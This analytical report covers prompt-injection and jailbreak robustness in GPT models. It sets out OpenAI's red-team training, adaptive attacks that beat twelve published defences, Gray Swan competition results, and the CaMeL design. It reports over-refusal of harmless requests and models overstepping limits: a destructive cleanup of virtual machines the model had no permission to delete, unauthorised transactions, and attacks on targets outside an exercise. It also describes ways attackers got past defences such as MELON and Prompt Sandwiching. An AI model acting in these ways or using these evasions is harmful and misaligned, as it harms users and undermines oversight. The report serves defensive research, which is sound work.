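| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly worse than GPT-5.5 on high-risk biology and clearly better on severe violence. The other three differences were within the margin of error.

The test exaggerates the gap between generations because attacker models wrote its prompts to jailbreak past GPT models. If two equally vulnerable models each fail on their own random tenth of all prompts, and a tester collects prompts that jailbreak the first model, the first will refuse none of them and the second will refuse about 90%. Successive GPT models share many weaknesses, so the real exaggeration should be smaller than in this example. The multi-turn test largely avoids the problem because its attackers respond to each model's answers.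 All three GPT-6 models improved on that test too.

Half of the prompts in each category came from an attacker that OpenAI had held out of training. OpenAI reports only combined scores for the two halves, but these limit what the held-out scores could be. Astra refused 97.3% of high-risk biology prompts overall, so it refused at least 94.6% of those from the held-out attacker, even if it refused all the others. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% overall, so it refused at most 11.6% of the held-out prompts. The improvement in that category therefore carried over to an attacker absent from training. In cybersecurity, the overall rise from 59.0% to 91.5% is compatible with no improvement on the held-out half.

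These gains didn't carry over automatically to GPT-6.2, whose jailbreak resistance slipped during development.

### The missing ablation

OpenAI has published no version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so the argument that training on those attacks changed the scores depends on ruling out other changes between releases as the cause.

Other measurements count against one rival explanation for GPT-5.6, that the model had become more careful in general. OpenAI found that in coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one case, it couldn't find three virtual machines it had permission to delete, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others. It was also slightly worse at not overwriting users' data, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5.

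Resistance improved mainly against prompt injections, which GPT-Red's attacks trained the models to resist, while jailbreak scores stayed about the same. A general improvement in recognising manipulation should have helped against jailbreaks too. The difference is fairly good evidence that training aimed at injections caused the improvement, though it can't separate GPT-Red's contribution from that of other injection training or better instruction-hierarchy data.

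The GPT-Red announcement reports that GPT-Red's success rate fell with each release, while OpenAI was training stronger precursors with more compute. This pattern also suggests that red-team training helped, but the models' general abilities were growing over the same period, so the trend alone can't show how much of the decline came from each.

Astra's improvement is much harder to attribute because almost everything improved at once. OpenAI also tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Without a confirmation policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions in 38.0% of the relevant cases and Astra in 6.8%. An agent that hesitates to spend money when its instructions are unclear will probably also hesitate to follow an injected instruction to spend it.

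OpenAI says in its safety overview that it improved Astra's alignment at several stages of training, from the composition of the pre-training data to grading during reinforcement learning. It also taught Astra the Model Spec and how to identify and resist prompt injections. OpenAI credits "new training techniques for model robustness" with the higher refusal rate on cybersecurity jailbreak prompts, but doesn't explain them. Any of these changes could account for part of the 18-fold fall in successful indirect injections.

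OpenAI could learn more without retraining its flagship model by repeating the reinforcement learning for a small model such as Luna, once with the red-team attacks and once with ordinary tasks in their place. The result might not carry over exactly to a larger model, but it would be the first direct estimate of how training on the attacks affects a production model.

### Capability and over-refusal

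A model can resist injections by doing less. In the GPT-Red announcement, OpenAI reports that it tested for this with general capability tests and specially designed over-refusal tasks, and found that "all normal capabilities remain unaffected". It gives no scores and doesn't say what it compared GPT-5.6 with. If it used the previous release, other improvements could have hidden any harm from training on GPT-Red's attacks. If it used a copy trained without those attacks, OpenAI already has the missing ablation.

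Published scores rule out a large overall loss of ability. On HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' questions, the length-adjusted score rose from 51.8 for GPT-5.5 to 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for Astra. Models can therefore become more capable while undergoing red-team training, though the scores might have been higher without it.

The evidence on over-refusal is more mixed. OpenAI found that all the GPT-6 models balanced safety and helpfulness better than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 on challenging conversations drawn from real use. But in a biology test, the share of harmless requests that the models refused rose from 1.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2% for Astra, 3.6% for GPT-6 Sol and 4.2% for GPT-6 Luna. All three were still below GPT-5.5's 8.3%. OpenAI also warns that some of Luna's higher jailbreak scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate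 ones.

These tests cover requests for information. With prompt injection, the corresponding mistake is to treat harmless text as an attack, or to ignore a document's instructions when the user has asked the agent to follow them. The dots test could have measured this, since each run mixed 334 benign emails with 166 attacks. OpenAI reports that dots commonly flagged suspicious requests and held back risky actions, but doesn't report how often they did the same with benign emails.

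## Tests by outside attackers

OpenAI designed most of the tests described so far, and its own attacker models wrote most of the attacks. People and programs that had no part in training a model may try attacks its developer never thought of. There are fewer published results from such attackers for recent GPT models than for older ones, and the models do worse in them than in OpenAI's own tests.

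### Twelve published defences

Nine months before OpenAI announced GPT-Red, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) reported attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

In each attack, the attacker repeatedly proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the best attempts to write the next ones. Nasr and colleagues did this in four ways: with gradient calculations, which estimate how a change in wording would affect the model's output; with an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning; with a search program in which a language model modified earlier attacks; and with an online contest of more than 500 people. For each defence, they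 picked a method they thought likely to work and gave the attacker plenty of computing power. They also checked the attacks by hand to make sure none had scored well without actually working.

| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or repeated instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; up to 98% for RPO |
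| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| A separate program that screens text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% for PIGuard |
| A hidden check that attackers supposedly don't know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task for Data Sentinel; 76% for MELON, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

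The attacker could try many drafts, so most of these rates are closer to the share of tasks the attacker broke than to the share of attempts that worked. The defences also faced different tasks, so the table shouldn't be read as a ranking.

Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model on task. One successful attack presented the malicious step as a prerequisite for that request, so repeating the request didn't help. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, MELON attributes them to an injection. An attacker who knew this wrote injections that told the agent to do nothing harmful during the summary.

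The three defences based on training did no better than the others. Their developers had fine-tuned models on attacks generated by fixed rules and optimisation programs, hoping the models would learn to resist other attacks too. MetaSecAlign let through 2% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, and 96% of the adapted ones. The attacker trained by reinforcement learning mostly got past such defences by imitating system messages, a form of the role confusion described earlier.

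People were the most successful attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the contestants together broke every scenario, while the search program broke 69%.

### Whether the criticism applies to a live attacker

Nasr and colleagues criticise training on fixed or weak attacks but make an exception for training that searches for new attacks as the model changes, as GPT-Red's self-play does. Wallace and colleagues cite the study when explaining why they trained an attacker instead of relying on collected attacks. Nasr is an author of both papers.

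The exception rests on experience with image classifiers, where a search can come close to the worst possible attack, and it covers only the kinds of attack used in training. One of the 12 defences, Data Sentinel, came fairly close to using a live attacker in training. It asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. Its developers trained it with a min-max objective to catch attacks that adapt, but Nasr and colleagues still got past it by redefining the terms of the user's task. Data Sentinel is a single detector and not a whole language model, but its failure shows that training against one attacker doesn't guarantee protection from a different one.

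Whether the exception also covers GPT-5.6 depends on whether GPT-Red kept adapting its attacks during GPT-5.6's training, and OpenAI's accounts don't make that clear. Either way, Nasr and colleagues' advice about testing applies. They warn developers not to treat beating automated attacks as the goal of a defence, because resisting them is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red and also uses it for its main injection scores.

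### The 2025 injection competition

In the public competition, people made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents. Gray Swan ran it with British and American government institutes and with AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. The companies helped design the scenarios, but anyone could enter.

Participants chose a scenario and one of 13 models from nine developers, whose names the organisers hid. They then wrote text for one fixed place in the material the agent would read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox. The attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, a program checked the agent's actions and a language model judged its reply.

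Agents that used tools such as email or shopping services were the easiest to attack, with 4.82% of attempts succeeding. The success rate was 3.13% for agents operating a computer through screenshots and 2.51% for coding agents. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, so participants showed no sign of running out of weaknesses to find.

Dziemian and colleagues found that general ability did not reliably predict resistance to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of graduate-level science, but attacks succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Across all the models, the correlation between the science score and the attack success rate was −0.31, too weak to be statistically significant with so few models. Dziemian and colleagues think the developer's training matters more. But training for resistance evidently isn't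 enough by itself. Meta trained SecAlign 70B specifically against injections, yet it belonged to the open-weight group, whose models generally resisted attacks less well than the Claude and GPT families.

To measure whether attacks transfer between models, Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of previously successful attacks against every model. The 44 rerun attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5 or GPT-5.1 worked 1% to 5% of the time on Opus 4.5 and more than 10% of the time on each of the other models.

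This pattern supports OpenAI's decision to train GPT-Red against its strongest models, since attacks that beat a strong model seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share. It also means that an attack that works on another company's best model may work on a GPT model too. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, and 44 attacks is a small sample.

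Dziemian and colleagues go too far in describing their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. They reason that participants knew the conversation and the exact action they had to cause, but the rates also depend on the attackers' skill and patience, and GPT-Red later did much better than people against GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's replica.

### Injection tests of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

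Gray Swan also turns attacks from its competitions into benchmarks. Selected attacks are much more effective than average ones. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single very strong attack from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark worked 4.7% of the time. When attackers made 100 attempts, at least one worked 63% of the time, and rates for models such as GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

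For newer models, most published results come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, though Gray Swan ran the tests. Schneier quotes Anthropic's July figures, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives results on a newer version of the benchmark from September. *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a post by the German IT company ctsd, reports that Astra fails against 8.5% of indirect injections and Opus 5 against 4.8%. The Opus 5 figure matches the rate Anthropic reports for attacks that succeed within 15 attempts, so the Astra figure probably also covers 15 attempts.

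| Model | Success within 15 attempts, July version | Success within 15 attempts, September version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | — | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | — |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | — | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | — | 1.0% |

The two columns aren't comparable because Anthropic changed the test for September. It added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the rate for Opus 5 more than doubled. It also stopped reporting older models that recent competitions had targeted, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models. If the newer version would also have been harder for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra improved on Sol by more than the fall from 20.0% to 8.5% suggests.

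Even so, Astra seems to have improved less against these attacks than against GPT-Red's. If Astra's 8.5% is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts works, the average chance for a single attempt must be at least a fifteenth of that, or 0.57%. That is nearly three times the 0.21% that OpenAI measured with GPT-Red. Sol's rate was 3.1% on Gray Swan's attacks and 3.77% on GPT-Red's. The rate therefore fell 18-fold from Sol to Astra against GPT-Red and at most about 5.5-fold against Gray Swan's attacks, though the September version was harder, which makes the improvement look somewhat smaller than it was.

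The benchmark has two weaknesses. Gray Swan chose recorded attacks that had worked on many models, so the results for 15 attempts don't show how a model would fare against an attacker who learns from each failure. Anthropic also believes that Gray Swan tests other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards beyond the model. The GPT scores may therefore reflect the model plus some of the product's safeguards.

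None of these tests isolates the effect of red-team training, because they compare released models that differ in many other ways. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same, but both had trained on attacks from a red-team model, so their similar scores don't show that such training has no effect. Both versions of the benchmark predate GPT-6.2.

### The same model against a stronger attacker

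Anthropic's September card also shows how much a score can depend on the attacker. Gray Swan sells an attacker program called Shade, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human red-teamers. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each scenario against newer ones. When Opus 5 had reasoning on and no safeguards against injection, 2.68% of the attempts succeeded.

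Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model and the same 40 scenarios, 90.93% of its attempts succeeded. Anthropic considers this attacker's advantage unrealistic because it practised on the test scenarios, which is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a real-world risk. But the earlier attacker had practised on them too, so the comparison still shows that a model can have a low attack success rate against one trained attacker and a very high rate against another. The card reports Shade results only for Claude models, so how GPT-5.6 or Astra would fare is unknown.

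Some models resisted attacks better. The stronger version of Shade never succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, a safety classifier had sent about 64% of requests to an older model, and those may have included the ones most open to attack.

These results are for models without their injection safeguards. In the full product, Anthropic adds probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. With the probes on, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93% to 18.21% of attempts, but Shade still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. In browser tests, Anthropic also adds a classifier that can block dangerous actions. With both safeguards, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios, compared with 2.64% of attempts without them. The Decoder reported a similar result for Opus 5 in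 July, with no successes in 129 scenarios. The attacks in the September browser test came from earlier work against Claude Opus 4.7, so they weren't adapted to the newer models.

### Jailbreak tests

Outside tests of jailbreaks more often cover the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in May 2025 as part of a continuing collaboration. The jailbreak scores in OpenAI's Astra card leave out such safeguards, so they don't measure the same thing as these outside tests.

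*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the AI Security Institute's testers broke every frontier model they tried, but that for some models the time required rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. Davies attributes the increase to engineering effort rather than greater intelligence, since scores on capability tests explain only about 10% of the variation in resistance. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also finds that the best-protected models require longer and more sophisticated attacks, though only for certain kinds of harmful request.

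GPT-5.5 was among the models that failed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for its cyber safeguards. The jailbreak produced forbidden content for every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in multi-turn agent tasks. This result concerns only jailbreaks, whereas OpenAI's red-team training had until then focused on prompt injections.

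*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AI Security Institute, 2026) addresses a different problem, since nobody tried to trick the model. The institute gave Astra a simulated cybersecurity evaluation with its cyber classifiers off, and Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. A model that gets better at ignoring a stranger's instructions can still get worse at staying within its user's.

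### Limiting what an agent can do

In the GPT-Red paper, Wallace and colleagues argue that each more robust GPT model will give the next attacker more to learn from, and that the stronger attacker will then help train a more robust model. They call this cycle a flywheel. They also write that "robustness remains far from solved", and hope only that the method will let OpenAI keep pace with more capable attackers.

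Critics of relying on training accept that it can lower the rate of successful attacks, but object that nobody can say how often the best attack would succeed, as the two versions of Shade illustrate. Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, though developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A reader replied under the post that the paper it linked to is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might separate trusted and untrusted text. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of roughly that kind, which restrict what agents can do and stop untrusted text from steering them.

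Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues built a well-known example, CaMeL, which they described in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. Five of them also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*. CaMeL doesn't try to make the language model harder to fool. It restricts what a fooled model can cause. If Maya asked a CaMeL assistant what she has on tomorrow, it would work like this:

1. One model, which sees only Maya's question, writes a short program that fetches tomorrow's events and lists them.
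2. Ordinary software runs the program.
3. If the program needs details from an event description, a second model extracts them. This model has no tools.
4. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and who may receive it, and checks every tool call against a set of security rules.

The stranger's invitation can't add a step that renames Maya's meetings, because the program existed before any model read the invitation. CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't change which steps the program contains, and that data can't go anywhere the rules forbid. If the software and the rules are correct, this holds however skilled the attacker is. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the answer is true, because the stranger can still lie about when the meeting starts or trick the second model into reporting the wrong time.

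CaMeL makes an agent less useful. It completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence. It also needs extra model calls, and somebody has to write the security rules. If those rules require Maya to approve too many actions, she may start approving them without reading.

Taking tools away would often reduce an agent's usefulness more than CaMeL does. In the competition, the harmful action, such as marking an email as read, was always close to the agent's real work. An email assistant that could never mark emails as read would be safer but much less useful. CaMeL can allow the action when the user's request calls for it and leave it out of the program otherwise.

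OpenAI adds other safeguards against the failures that remain after training. In the Astra card, OpenAI says that classifiers in the product make jailbreaks much harder, and that it monitors all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's always-on agents also have a policy on when to ask the user before acting.

Extra layers of defense help, but most of them are models too, and an attacker can adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues got past every detector they tested, even in combination, though they still recommend detectors against less sophisticated attacks. Anthropic's probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but at least one of the 200 attempts still succeeded in every scenario. A confirmation step is closer to CaMeL if ordinary software enforces it. If the model decides when to request confirmation, an injection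 that manipulates the model can also make it skip the request.

CaMeL helps most when the request itself determines what the agent should do, as Maya's does. It helps much less if Maya asks her assistant to go through her inbox and deal with whatever comes up, because the right steps then depend on what the emails contain. The agent has to act on some requests from strangers and ignore others, so it still needs a model trained to tell them apart. Fixed rules can at least stop it from sending money or private files without Maya's approval.
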